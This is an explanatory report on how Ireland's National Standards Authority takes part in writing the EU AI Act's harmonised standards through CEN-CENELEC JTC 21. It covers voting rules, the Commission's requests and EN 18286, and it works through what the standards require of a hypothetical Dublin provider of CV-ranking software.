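# Ireland's part in writing the EU's AI standards: NSAI and CEN-CENELEC JTC 21

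## What the AI Act leaves to standards, and what the Commission requested

The National Standards Authority of Ireland (NSAI) is the state body that represents Ireland in European and international standards work. It is one of the national bodies that write and vote on the technical standards that companies and regulators across the European Union will use to assess high-risk AI systems. These standards have the same legal effect throughout the EU, regardless of how Ireland voted.

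The standards support the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which entered into force on 1 August 2024. The Act's heaviest duties concern high-risk AI systems, which are either used for a sensitive purpose listed in Annex III or part of a product regulated under Annex I. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives software that sorts job applicants' CVs and AI in robot-assisted surgery as examples. Most of these duties fall on the provider, the company or body that develops the system, or has it developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name.

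Articles 8 to 15 set requirements for the system, from risk management to cybersecurity, and Article 17 requires the provider to run a quality management system. The wording is broad. For example, Article 15 requires "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" but gives no figure for what is appropriate in a CV-sorting tool.

For decades, EU product law has set out what a product must achieve and left standards bodies to write down how to achieve it. The German government's page *AI standardisation* explains that this lets technical detail follow the state of the art while the protective aims stay fixed in law. The EU chose to apply this method to AI. The Internet Policy Review article *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* points out that earlier EU digital laws, such as the General Data Protection Regulation, took a different approach,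 while the AI Act drew on product safety rules.

### The presumption of conformity

Article 40 links the AI Act to harmonised standards, which are European standards written in answer to a formal Commission request. Its current text is on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 40* page. Once the Official Journal of the EU has published a harmonised standard's reference, authorities must presume that a high-risk system conforming to the standard meets the requirements it covers.

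A provider has to meet Articles 8 to 15 whether or not it follows a standard, but the presumption of conformity shifts the burden of proof. If the provider follows a cited standard, public authorities have to disprove conformity, according to the European Commission's answers to common questions about AI standards. For example, a firm selling CV-sorting software would show that it followed the standard, and an authority that objected would have to demonstrate that the system still breaks the law. If there were no cited standard, the firm would have to decide for itself what "appropriate" accuracy means and be ready to defend that decision.

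The Commission checks standards, which other bodies write, before citing them by publishing their references in the Official Journal. Under Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012, the general law on European standardisation, it assesses whether a standard complies with its request and satisfies the legal requirements the standard aims to cover, and only then publishes the reference. A company can follow an uncited standard but gains no presumption of conformity from it. EN 18286, on quality management, was uncited for about three months after its adoption, which Digital Policy Alert dates to 12 July 2026, with citation on 14 October. As of early December 2026, it is the only AI Act standard known to have been cited.

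Article 40 also grants the presumption only "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements", so complying with a standard on logging does not help a provider when an authority questions its training data. Every harmonised standard shows these limits in Annex Z, which matches its clauses to articles of the Act and lists the relevant requirements the standard does not cover.

The first paragraph of Article 40 ties the presumption of conformity for high-risk systems to Section 2 of the chapter, which ends at Article 15. But the one cited standard is about quality management, which is required by Article 17, in Section 3. The Digital Omnibus on AI, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), added a subparagraph to Article 40 about standards for "joint compliance and presumption of conformity" with Sections 2 and 3 and with the product laws in Annex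 I. So lawmakers seem to have assumed that the presumption can cover Article 17, but they left the first paragraph unchanged.

Using a standard remains voluntary. A provider may meet the law by its own methods, but it must then prove that they work. Some manufacturers that do this must also have an outside body assess their product. Certain product laws allow a manufacturer to assess its own product if it has applied harmonised standards. Under Article 43 of the AI Act, a manufacturer whose product contains a high-risk AI system keeps that option only if it has also applied harmonised standards, or the Commission's substitute for them, covering every requirement in Section 2. The manufacturer therefore loses the option if even one requirement has neither a standard nor a substitute.

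### Common specifications

Article 41, set out on the European Commission's *Article 41* page, allows the Commission to write substitute technical rules itself, called common specifications, if a request for standards has failed. A request fails if no standards organisation accepts it, or if the resulting standards miss the deadline, deal insufficiently with fundamental rights, or do not comply with the request. Even then, the Commission may act only if the Official Journal contains no reference to a harmonised standard covering the requirements and none is likely "within a reasonable period".

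CEN and CENELEC, the two European organisations that received the request, have already missed their deadline. The reasonable period, which Article 41 does not define, still restrains the Commission. MLex's *EU Commission not considering mandatory requirements despite AI standards delays* reported that the Commission had no plans at that point to use its Article 41 power.

Common specifications give the same presumption of conformity as a cited standard, and the Commission must repeal them once it cites a standard on the same requirements. They are stricter for providers, however, because a firm that departs from them must justify its own solution as at least equivalent, while a firm that ignores a harmonised standard only loses the presumption. MLex's word "mandatory" slightly overstates this obligation.

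NSAI and its volunteers from industry and universities represent Ireland in writing standards. For common specifications, the Irish government would take that role through a committee of member-state representatives. The government could also object afterwards, since Article 41 requires the Commission to assess a member state's detailed explanation of why a specification falls short of the Act's requirements.

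### CEN, CENELEC and JTC 21

CEN and CENELEC are associations of national standards bodies. CENELEC handles electrical engineering and CEN most other fields. In June 2021, two months after the Commission proposed the AI Act, they set up Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21) to draft European standards on AI. Danish Standards, the Danish national body, runs its secretariat, according to CEN-CENELEC's page on the committee. CEN-CENELEC's *Business Plan for JTC 21* (2022) bases the economic case on having one European standard in place of 34 conflicting national ones.

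Experts join through their national bodies, so an Irish engineer or academic applies to NSAI. According to the secretariat's slides in the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), organisations from more than 20 countries take part, including large and small businesses, researchers, consumer groups and other non-governmental organisations. Commission officials attend the meetings and comment on whether drafts fit the Act, but do not write the drafts.

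JTC 21 adopts international AI standards that suit European needs. These come from SC 42, a committee run jointly by ISO and IEC, the worldwide standards organisations. The Vienna Agreement between CEN and ISO allows CEN to adopt an international standard in full or refer to it. The Commission prefers this route where it works, but JTC 21 has to write its own standard where the international one's definitions or aims differ from those of the Act.

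The best-known case is ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard on AI management systems. The Commission concluded that the standard's goals and definitions did not match the quality management system that Article 17 of the Act requires, and asked for a new standard, which became EN 18286.

### The requests of 2023 and 2025

The Commission adopted its first standardisation request on 22 May 2023. iTeh's catalogue lists it as *M/593*, the number standards bodies use. The AI Act was still a proposal, so the request supported "Union policy on artificial intelligence" in general and took its technical areas from the draft law. CEN and CENELEC accepted the request and began work while Parliament and the member states were still changing the draft.

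The European Commission adopted a second request, known as M/613, on 23 June 2025 in its *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025). People in the field usually call it an amendment, as does CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), and the Commission used that word in the title of its *Draft standardisation request amending implementing decision C(2023)3215* (2025). The adopted decision repeals and replaces the 2023 request. The difference matters little, because the Commission kept the same ten areas.

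| Area requested | Main article of the AI Act | What the 2025 request specifies |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Article 9 | A continuous process over the system's whole life; risk combines the probability and the severity of harm |
| Governance and quality of datasets | Article 10 | All elements of the article |
| Record keeping through logging | Article 12 | All elements of the article |
| Transparency and information for users | Article 13 | All elements of the article, with "deployers" as the Act's term for users |
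| Human oversight | Article 14 | All elements of the article |
| Accuracy | Article 15(3) | Providers select, declare and validate metrics; accuracy means ability to do the intended task, which is wider than statistical accuracy |
| Robustness | Article 15(4) | All elements of the paragraph |
| Cybersecurity | Article 15(5) | Account taken of the EU's separate cybersecurity law for digital products |
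| Quality management, including monitoring after sale | Article 17 | All elements of the article |
| Conformity assessment | Article 43 | Procedures for self-assessment and for assessment by an outside body |

Technical documentation, the subject of Article 11, has no row of its own. The Commission told CEN and CENELEC to cover it in the other standards, chiefly the one on quality management. Article 40 also obliges the Commission to request deliverables on documenting and reducing the energy and other resources that high-risk systems consume, but none of the ten areas mentions energy or resource use.

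The 2025 request differed in content mainly because it asked for harmonised standards to support a law already in force. The Commission rewrote the detailed requirements to match the Act's final articles and forbade definitions that contradict those in the Act. It also required CEN and CENELEC to report jointly every three months instead of every six, and to give it access to their overall project plan. The new deadline was 31 August 2025, ten weeks after the decision. The request expires on 28 February 2027, and any standard unfinished by then will presumably need an extended or new request.

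Under the request, standards must reflect the "state of the art", which the Commission describes as a developed stage of technical capability that practitioners accept as good practice. This need not include the latest experimental research. That is sensible for a document that a small company has to implement, but because the field changes quickly, it also means that the standards will lag behind the systems they govern.

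### Fundamental rights and who takes part

Product standards traditionally deal with physical safety, which engineers can check by testing a guard or measuring a temperature. The AI Act also protects fundamental rights, and whether a hiring tool discriminates is partly a legal and moral judgement. In its 2025 request, the Commission requires standards that help eliminate or minimise risks to the rights in the EU Charter. It also instructs CEN and CENELEC to gather expertise on fundamental rights and data protection, since their usual experts may lack it.

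The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) had raised this problem about the first request, warning that standards bodies might have neither the expertise nor the incentive to serve the public interest. The Commission had written that the public interest should have a "prominent role" in the work. ICCL replied that it was unclear how anyone would check this when some participants' business models might conflict with it. The 2025 request omits the sentence about the public interest. As a check, it requires CEN and CENELEC to report how they ensured conformity with fundamental rights law and how they enabled small firms and civil society to take part effectively. This only partly answers ICCL's concern, because the organisations report on themselves.

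The request requires drafters to involve small and medium-sized firms and to consider their costs, particularly in the standards on quality management and conformity assessment. JTC 21's task group on inclusiveness publishes a newsletter, with help from the European Trade Union Confederation, to draw in people who would not otherwise follow the work.

Corporate Europe Observatory, which monitors lobbying in Brussels, complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. The Commission's reply, which the Ombudsman published, refers to a meeting in January 2025 about the transparency rules at CEN and CENELEC and the range of experts in JTC 21. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission on 27 November 2026 to make the development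 of AI standards more transparent.

Standards bodies normally sell the finished standards, but in March 2024 the Court of Justice of the EU recognised an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards. Right to Know, one of the two organisations that brought the case, is Irish. The 2025 request acknowledges the judgment and accepts that people may ask for AI standards under the EU's rules on access to documents.

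### General-purpose models

Article 40 extends the presumption to general-purpose AI models, the large models that underlie chatbots and many other products, but no standard can yet provide it. The European Parliament's *AI Act – Implementation timeline*, updated by its research service on 21 October 2026, found that the Commission had not yet issued a request for such models. The Commission points their developers to a voluntary code of practice, which it presents as a comparable practical tool. The code offers developers who sign it guidance on meeting their obligations, but only compliance with a harmonised standard brings the presumption of conformity.

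## How a draft becomes a standard, and what NSAI does at each stage

EN 18286, the quality management standard, took about two and a half years to go from a proposal in spring 2024 to citation in October 2026. A national body such as NSAI has a task at nearly every stage of the procedure.

### From work item to public enquiry

A standard starts as a work item, a project with a defined scope. If the Commission has requested the standard, the national bodies, including NSAI, vote on opening the project, and the internal regulations of CEN-CENELEC (2026) require at least five of them to commit to taking part. JTC 21's working group on operational aspects launched the proposal for the quality management standard in spring 2024, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024). Once a project opens, NSAI may not publish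 an Irish standard that conflicts with the planned European one.

A working group then writes the text. NSAI nominates Irish experts, but they serve "in a personal capacity" and not as delegates. Under the rules, the experts do not have to argue for their country's position, but they should know it, so that the national bodies are less likely to reject the draft later.

As a draft matures, JTC 21 circulates it for comment. ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reported that the committee draft of EN 18286 drew more than 1,100 comments and the risk management draft more than 1,300. Drafts are still confidential at this point, so an Irish company that wants details has to go through NSAI.

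When JTC 21's chair judges that the members have reached consensus, the draft goes to public enquiry. If the members cannot agree, a majority can send it forward. The enquiry lasts 12 weeks, or 16 if a member asks for more time beforehand. During the enquiry, the national bodies comment on the draft and cast a first vote. According to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18286*, the enquiry on EN 18286 began on 30 October 2025.

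The enquiry is the main chance for people outside the committees to affect the text. NSAI runs a web portal, "Your Standards, Your Say", where the public can comment on open drafts. The mirror committee then decides which comments Ireland submits. If an Irish law conflicts with the draft, NSAI has until the end of the enquiry to request a national deviation.

### From comments to citation

JTC 21 must decide how to handle each comment. It may delegate the work to a working group but must approve the result. In its 2025 report on the EU standardisation regulation, CEN stated that it had replied to all comments from national bodies and taken due account of them, though a reply does not mean that the drafters changed the text.

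If the enquiry vote is positive and JTC 21 accepts no technical changes, it can skip the formal vote and publish. It can also hold a second enquiry, but not a third. Otherwise the national bodies have eight weeks to vote yes or no on a final text. They cannot attach conditions, and a body that votes no must give its reasons. After that, CEN and CENELEC normally correct only obvious errors and keep other comments for the next review, which may be five years away. So a country that wants different wording has to get it before the formal vote. (In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC shortened this procedure for some delayed AI standards.)

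The formal vote on EN 18286 closed on 11 June 2026, according to iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence*. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the standard's publication on 30 July.

NSAI must then adopt the standard as an Irish one, normally within six months, and withdraw any Irish standard that conflicts with it. It may not change the content, even if Ireland voted against the standard. The Irish version carries the prefix I.S. EN. For example, NSAI published *I.S. EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026* on 2 April 2026 and sells it for €82 before VAT.

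NSAI has no formal part in the last step, the Commission's assessment and citation. But the Commission's opinion can matter earlier. While EN 18286 was at enquiry, CEN-CENELEC's *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act* made the publication of the remaining standards conditional on "a positive assessment from the Commission".

### What an Irish vote can decide

Each JTC 21 project follows the voting rules of either CEN or CENELEC. EN 18286 was a CEN project. CEN adopts a standard if the vote passes two tests:

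- at least 55% of the members voting are in favour, and
- their countries have at least 65% of the population of all the countries voting.

Abstentions do not count in either test. For standards that the Commission has requested, CEN counts the votes twice, once across all 34 members and once across the 29 from the European Economic Area (EEA), which here means the 27 EU countries, Norway and Iceland. CEN and CENELEC introduced this double count for decisions launched from 10 July 2023, to comply with a change in EU law (CEN-CENELEC, 2023).

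The EEA count has priority. If it is positive, CEN adopts the standard. If it is negative but the count of all members is positive, CEN-CENELEC's *Voting policy* calls the result "pending". JTC 21 then discusses the result and advises CEN's Technical Board. If the board finds no consensus, its EEA members take a final weighted vote.

CEN's table lists Ireland's population as 5.38 million, which is 0.86% of the total for all 34 countries and 1.18% of the EEA members' 456.16 million. Ireland counts for as much as Germany in the first test but less than a fifteenth as much in the second.

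Suppose that all the other EEA members vote on a standard, and that Germany, France and Denmark oppose it while the remaining 25 support it. The opponents have 158.0 million people. The EEA count then depends on Ireland:

| Ireland's vote | Members in favour | Population in favour | EEA count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 26 of 29 | 298.2 of 456.2 million (65.4%) | Positive |
| Abstention | 25 of 28 | 292.8 of 450.8 million (64.9%) | Negative |
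| No | 25 of 29 | 292.8 of 456.2 million (64.2%) | Negative |

An abstention has the same effect here as a no, because it removes Ireland's population from the supporting side. But Ireland's vote matters in this example only because of which other countries oppose the standard. If Denmark supported the standard, it would pass however Ireland voted, and if Austria opposed it instead of Denmark, the EEA count would be negative however Ireland voted. Even where Ireland's vote decides the EEA count, it may only delay the standard, because if the five non-EEA members voted in favour, the count of all members would be positive and the result would be pending.

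Most votes are probably much less close than this. JTC 21 accepted the proposal to adopt ISO/IEC 42001 as a European standard by 21 votes to none, with five abstentions, and Ireland could not have changed that result alone. In a CENELEC project, where the threshold is 71%, Ireland would have somewhat more weight, with 7 of the EEA members' 333 weighted votes, or 2.1%.

NSAI also has a default voting policy, which its committee on information and communications technology (ICT) mentions in its *Annual Report 2024* and *Annual Report 2025*. The policy ensures that NSAI answers every ballot, as its membership of international committees requires. It presumably applies when the Irish experts have not settled a position. Neither report states whether the default is to approve, to abstain or something else. The default could matter in a close vote, as the table shows.

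### Influence through drafting

CEN weights votes by population, but not comments or drafting. An Irish comment has the same standing in the procedure as a German one, and one person who drafts text or submits well-argued comments can affect a document that hundreds of people will discuss.

Two examples from the Netherlands come from work on the risk management standard. Koen Holtman, a Dutch expert, wrote the style guide for contributions to the standard's catalogue of AI risks. The working group also drew on PLOT4ai, a library of threats designed by Isabel Barberá, a privacy engineer based in the Netherlands. This kind of influence also has limits, as JTC 21 later decided to move the catalogue from the standard to a separate document.

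Taking part also requires time and money. In slides for a CEN-CENELEC seminar (2026), the trade unions complained that only "professional" standardisers can afford to take part and that changing a standard's content is hard. They added that they also find it hard to influence votes because they do not have an expert in each of the 34 national bodies. NSAI's experts have the backing of a national body, but those who join drafting projects usually have a meeting every month.

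### The Irish mirror committee

NSAI set up its mirror committee on AI, SC 18, in 2018. It follows both SC 42 and JTC 21. NSAI's *ICT Standards Committee* page describes members working as contributing experts, delegates, and leaders of groups and projects. NSAI's ICT subcommittees generally meet at least twice a year.

NSAI lists 46 members for SC 18, more than for any of its other ICT subcommittees. The next largest, on information security, has 35. These figures may be out of date, because every membership figure in the 2025 report's table is the same as in the 2024 report's, although NSAI wrote in the later report that it had added new experts. It probably reused the table.

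If the figure of 46 is about right, Ireland is well represented for its size. CADE's *European experts convene in Stavanger to harmonise AI standards* reported over 1,000 specialists in the national mirror committees in May 2025, so Ireland would have supplied up to 4.6% of them, about four times its share of the EEA's population.

Neither annual report names the members, but most of those who can be identified from other sources come from ADAPT, a state-funded research centre with staff at Trinity College Dublin. Dave Lewis, ADAPT's interim director in early 2024, and Delaram Golpayegani are both members. Golpayegani researches how to document the risks of AI systems in line with the AI Act, according to Trinity College Dublin's *Dr. Delaram Golpayegani*. David Filip was the committee's first chair and the first head of SC 42's trustworthiness group while working at ADAPT, according to the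 ADAPT Centre.

By 2023, NSAI listed Filip under Huawei. Outsiders cannot easily follow such moves. Corporate Europe Observatory argued in its complaint to the European Ombudsman that the public should know the affiliations of experts who draft rules with legal effect.

Some of the money comes from StandICT.eu, an EU-funded project that gives fellowships to standards experts. According to its *NSAI* page, the project has funded members of NSAI working groups. Its financial coordinator is Dublin City University (StandICT.eu, *Following the Fellows*).

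### Where Irish experts lead

The leading posts that NSAI lists in AI are all international. In SC 42, its experts hold these:

- convenor (chair) of the working group on trustworthiness, for which NSAI also provides the secretariat
- convenor of the working group on foundational standards
- convenor of a joint group with ISO's committee on financial services, which first appears in the 2025 report
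- project editor of ISO/IEC 42001

An NSAI expert also acts as liaison to the European Commission for JTC 1, the ISO and IEC information technology committee that includes SC 42.

NSAI lists no post held by its experts in JTC 21. It does list their posts in other European committees, such as the chair of CEN's committee on digital skills, so it would have had good reason to include one in JTC 21. An Irish expert could still edit a JTC 21 project without appearing in the list, but there is no sign of one. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence* page on EN 18286 names a German convenor, Christian Grafenauer, and StandICT.eu's *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act* names a French one, Patrick Bezombes, for JTC 21's guide to the standards. StandICT.eu lists only people it has funded, so these pages do not rule out an Irish editor.

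The international posts can affect European standards indirectly, because JTC 21 adopts or draws on SC 42's work. For example, the trustworthiness group developed ISO/IEC 12792, which classifies the information needed to make AI systems transparent. ETUC expected the standard to influence JTC 21's drafts. But a convenor's main job is to run the group. CEN and CENELEC require the chair of a technical committee to set national views aside and give the chair no vote.

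NSAI also co-hosted JTC 21's ninth plenary with Microsoft, at Microsoft Ireland's offices in Leopardstown, Dublin, from 12 to 14 February 2024. Hosting gave Ireland visibility and contacts, but no extra vote. NSAI's *Ireland hosts plenary sessions on standards development in AI* reports that over 80 experts attended. It was the first plenary since EU lawmakers had provisionally agreed on the AI Act, and committees of the European Parliament voted on the text the same week. NSAI and ADAPT held a public panel at Trinity Business School, and NSAI filmed 15 video clips with participants for publication.

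NSAI planned to host JTC 1 in Dublin in November 2026 and expected more than 100 delegates. It has not yet published its report covering that year.

### What the 2023 Roadmap promised

In July 2023, NSAI published its *AI Standards & Assurance Roadmap*, a plan the government had asked for in its 2021 national AI strategy. Three of the roadmap's ten actions concern participation. NSAI undertook to maximise the participation and influence of Irish experts, and to build a more diverse mirror committee with small firms, start-ups, legal and ethical experts and the public. It also promised to look into funding, such as travel costs, for independent experts and those from small organisations, civil society and research.

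Progress on these promises is hard to measure. NSAI chose indicators for them, including the number of people from small firms, research and civil society who represent Ireland in working groups, but it does not report that number for 2024 or 2025. It also does not mention an Irish travel fund, so experts without an employer to pay for their travel may have to rely on programmes like StandICT.eu. The 2025 report lists support for small firms as a task for 2026, three years after the Roadmap.

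The other standards actions are more modest. NSAI planned an awareness campaign and more research proposals that include standards work. It also promised guidance by early 2024 linking standards to parts of the AI Act, provided the key harmonised standards were finished, but they were not.

NSAI also announced that it was preparing to seek designation as a notified body, an outside organisation that certifies high-risk AI systems under the Act. Its ICT committee's reports for 2024 and 2025 do not mention a designation, though that committee does not handle certification.

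### Is Ireland influential?

NSAI wrote in the Roadmap that Ireland was "at the forefront" of international AI standardisation and that NSAI played a leading role in international and European AI standards. The posts in SC 42 support the first claim. The evidence for a leading role in JTC 21 is thinner. It consists of a fairly large mirror committee, one plenary in Dublin and NSAI's own statements that its experts are active.

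Public evidence does not show how much Ireland influenced the drafts. NSAI's reports do not include Ireland's vote on EN 18286, the comments it sent or whether any of them changed the text. CEN and CENELEC share working documents only with the bodies that take part, and the published result of the ballot on ISO/IEC 42001 gives totals without naming countries.

The chair of NSAI's ICT committee came closest to stating an Irish view in the 2024 report. The chair warned that separate regional standards would burden manufacturers and welcomed JTC 21's adoption of international ones. That preference is natural for a country that hosts many of the world's largest technology companies. On quality management, however, the Commission asked for a separate European text. JTC 21 also adopted ISO/IEC 42001, the standard with the best-documented Irish contribution, and it is on sale in Ireland as an I.S.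 EN. But the Commission is not known to have cited it, so following it gives a company no presumption of conformity.

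## What the standards require of a provider

Suppose a company in Dublin sells software that employers use to rank job applicants by suitability, based on their CVs. Recruitment is one of the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the AI Act, so the company is the provider of a high-risk AI system, and the employers are its deployers. The high-risk rules apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027, according to *EN 18286*, a set of slides for the British standards body BSI (Naderi, Shahzad and Tirelli, 2026).

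Under Article 43, providers of recruitment software, such as this company, assess their own product. No outsider has to check the company's records before it starts selling, but an authority can demand them afterwards. BSI, which also sells certification, wrongly states on one of the slides that every high-risk provider will need a third-party assessment.

### Quality management: EN 18286

The quality management standard sets out how a provider must organise its work so that each of its AI systems complies with the Act. It defines quality as compliance with regulation, whereas the general standard ISO 9001 includes meeting customers' expectations. A ranking tool that employers like could therefore still count as poor quality if it doesn't comply with regulation.

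The table follows the October 2025 enquiry draft, prEN 18286, which the Greek standards body ELOT put online. The final version renumbered some subclauses.

| Clause | What the company does | Main records |
|---|---|---|
| 4. Quality management system | Decides which AI systems to cover and how each will meet the Act | Compliance strategy |
| 5. Management responsibility | Adopts a quality policy and assigns roles, including one for approving risk controls | Policy and description of roles |
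| 6. Planning | Sets verifiable objectives | Quality objectives |
| 7. Support | Provides competent staff and procedures for dealing with authorities | Evidence of competence |
| 8. Product realisation | Turns the law into testable requirements, then designs and tests the software | Requirements, test results, technical documentation, instructions for use |
| 9. Operation and control | Checks suppliers, controls changes, monitors the software in use and reports serious incidents | Supplier evaluations, change records, incident files |
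| 10. Performance evaluation | Reviews whether all this works | Review reports |

Naderi and colleagues compare Clauses 8 and 9 to product law and the other clauses to an ordinary management standard. A provider is more likely to fall short on Clauses 8 and 9, because a general handbook cannot supply evidence about a particular piece of software.

The compliance strategy will take more work now than later. For each requirement in Articles 9 to 15, the company chooses a cited harmonised standard, a common specification, another standard or its own solution. For either of the last two, it must justify its measures and give objective evidence that they meet the requirement. EN 18286 is the only standard cited so far, and of those requirements it covers only the basic duty in Article 11(1) to draw up technical documentation. The company therefore has to write this justification for all the others,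 even if it follows JTC 21's drafts.

Testing must include numerical limits, or other verifiable measures, for accepting the results, but the draft lets the provider choose the numbers. The draft also advises providers to consider consulting the people affected, and gives the example of recruitment software, where "it is essential to consult workers and workers' representatives". Because this example illustrates a recommendation ("should") rather than a requirement ("shall"), a provider could skip the consultation and still conform.

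After a sale, the company usually cannot see whom its customers interview or hire. It therefore has to tell employers in the instructions for use what to monitor, where this is necessary to reduce risk. If employers send no information back, the company may miss a pattern that no single employer could notice.

A breach of laws protecting fundamental rights counts as a serious incident. Suppose the company finds that its software has marked down women who took maternity leave. Once it establishes a causal link, or considers one reasonably plausible, it has at most 15 days to report to the authorities. It could easily fail to report in time if the support team treated the first complaint as an ordinary bug and never told the person responsible for incidents.

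Retraining carries a similar risk. If the company updates its model every month, it can document the planned changes in advance, along with their expected effects and test limits. An unplanned update that affected compliance would be a substantial modification, and the company would have to assess the software again.

### What Annex ZA covers

Annex ZA sets the limits of the presumption of conformity. In the October 2025 draft, it listed these parts of the Act:

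- Article 17(1), on what a quality management system must contain
- the first sentence of Article 11(1), which requires technical documentation before sale and updates afterwards
- Article 72, on monitoring after sale

The published standard may no longer cover Article 72. The company should check Annex ZA in its copy and any restrictions in Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, which Digital Policy Alert says cited the standard.

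The draft does not cover Article 17(2), which makes a provider's duties proportionate to its size, so a ten-person firm cannot rely on the standard to show that it has simplified its procedures by the right amount. The draft covers the duty to have a risk management system only if that system complies with Article 9. EN 18286 does not explain how to comply with Article 9, because JTC 21 is writing a separate standard on that.

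### The drafts and their stages

| Number | Title | Article served | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| prEN 18228 | AI Risk Management | 9 | Public enquiry; German comment period ended 11 November 2026 |
| prEN 18284 | Quality and governance of datasets in AI | 10 | Under development; enquiry not confirmed |
| prEN 18283 | Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems | 10(2)(f) and (g) | Under development; enquiry not confirmed |
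| prEN 18229-1 | AI trustworthiness framework – Part 1: Logging | 12 | Sent to public enquiry on 28 May 2026 |
| prEN 18229-2 | Part 2: Transparency | 13 | Under development; enquiry not confirmed |
| prEN 18229-3 | Part 3: Human oversight | 14 | Under development; enquiry not confirmed |
| prEN 18229, part number not confirmed | Accuracy and robustness | 15 | Under development; enquiry not confirmed |
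| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems | 15(5) | Under development; enquiry not confirmed |

The enquiry dates vary by country. The Greek standards body, ELOT, took comments on the risk management draft from 7 May to 30 June (ELOT, *AI Risk Management*, 2026), while its German counterpart, DIN, opened its enquiry on 11 September (DIN, 2026).

JTC 21 has also changed how it divides the trustworthiness framework. The framework used to have two parts, with accuracy and robustness as Part 2, and the BSI slides from July 2026 still show that division. Luxembourg's Portail Qualité now lists logging, transparency and human oversight as Parts 1 to 3, so a company that reads an older guide could buy the wrong document.

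### Risk management

iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management* reproduces the opening pages of the May 2026 draft. A provider identifies hazards from the intended use and foreseeable misuse of its system. It then estimates each risk from the probability and severity of harm, decides whether the risk is acceptable, and reduces it if not. Finally, it judges the risk that remains and keeps watching once customers use the system. The main records are a risk management plan and a risk management file, a term that JTC 21 took from the standard for medical devices.

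The draft treats interference with a fundamental right as harm, whether or not the person knows about it. This matters in recruitment, because an applicant whom the software ranks 80th for a discriminatory reason will probably never find out. Under the draft, people can also be vulnerable if their livelihood depends on an AI system's decisions. Some of the company's applicants would fit that description.

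Providers must set objective criteria for acceptable risk, but the draft "does not specify acceptable risk levels". Two companies could therefore tolerate different amounts of unfairness and both conform. The obvious mistake is to choose the criteria after seeing the test results. Dated records would help show that a company had not done this.

### Applicant data and bias

The dataset standard will set requirements for how a provider creates and manages its data. StandICT.eu's *Artificial Intelligence -- Quality and governance of datasets in AI* lists representativeness, relevance, completeness and correctness among the qualities it measures. Davenport's *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act* describes the June 2025 version, which has separate sections on raw data and on annotations, the labels that people attach to the data.

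The labels are probably the bigger problem for the Dublin company. If it trains its software on past hiring decisions, "hired" means that a recruiter liked the applicant, not necessarily that the applicant could do the job. The company should be able to show where each dataset came from, who labelled it and what the company removed from it.

Davenport's outline also stresses the "semantic independence" of test data. For example, many people send nearly the same CV to several employers. If one copy is in the training data and another in the test data, the software will look more accurate than it is.

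The bias standard supports the dataset standard, which relies on it for the Act's duties to examine data for bias and to prevent and reduce it. One simple check is to compare how often the software shortlists men and women. The figures here are only an illustration, and no pass mark in them comes from a standard:

| Vacancy | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 24 of 80 (30%) | 126 of 420 (30%) |
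| Marketing | 32 of 320 (10%) | 18 of 180 (10%) |
| Both | 56 of 400 (14%) | 144 of 600 (24%) |

Overall, the women's rate is 58% of the men's. If every applicant had the same chance, a gap this large would arise about one time in 10,000. But within each vacancy, the rates are equal. The overall gap exists because most of the women applied for the marketing job, which had fewer places per applicant.

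So a company that looked only at the totals might "correct" software that did not favour men for either job. It could also miss real bias, because if the women who applied for the sales job were better qualified than the men, the software could mark the women down and still shortlist both groups at the same rate. Small groups are even harder to check. If ten people from an ethnic minority apply, shortlisting one more raises the rate by ten percentage points.

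To run such a check for ethnicity or disability, the company needs sensitive data that most CVs do not contain, and the law strictly limits how that data can be used. Davenport, who convenes the working group on data, asked how anyone could standardise legal conditions such as "strictly necessary".

### Logging, transparency and human oversight

The logging draft, iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1*, requires a system to record events automatically. An authority or the provider should be able to use the logs to reconstruct how the system worked and check that it matched the version on sale. For a ranking, the system would probably need to record at least the software version, the job criteria, the scores and any change the recruiter made.

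How long the company keeps its logs depends partly on whether the harm is reversible. If it is irreversible, the logs must last until someone can identify the harm and trace its cause. A lost job opportunity is arguably irreversible, since the employer will have hired someone else. Article 19 of the Act sets a minimum of six months, which may be too short if a pattern of discrimination takes a year to appear. But CVs are personal data, so keeping everything indefinitely would create a data protection problem.

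The transparency part supports Article 13, which requires providers to give employers instructions that let them interpret the output and use it properly. A company that tested its software only on CVs in English should record this in the instructions, because an employer in Dublin may well receive CVs in other languages from people who trained and worked elsewhere.

Article 14, on human oversight, requires that a recruiter be able to understand the software's limits, overrule it and stop using it. If the screen shows only the top 20 applicants, the recruiter can reject someone on the list but cannot select the person ranked 21st. Useful records would include the design of the screen and tests of whether recruiters notice mistakes the company has planted.

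### Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity

The company must choose measures of accuracy, test against them and declare the results. Agreement with past recruiters is easy to measure, but software could score well by copying their prejudices. A better test would compare rankings with later performance at work, although employers know how people performed only if they hired them. JTC 21 is working on ISO/IEC 23282, an international standard on evaluating software that processes language, which could help with CVs.

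Robustness means that the software keeps working despite errors and changes. For instance, converting a CV from one file format to another should not move the applicant 30 places in the ranking. Retraining the software on people it recommended earlier can reinforce its mistakes, and Article 15(4) requires providers to address this risk.

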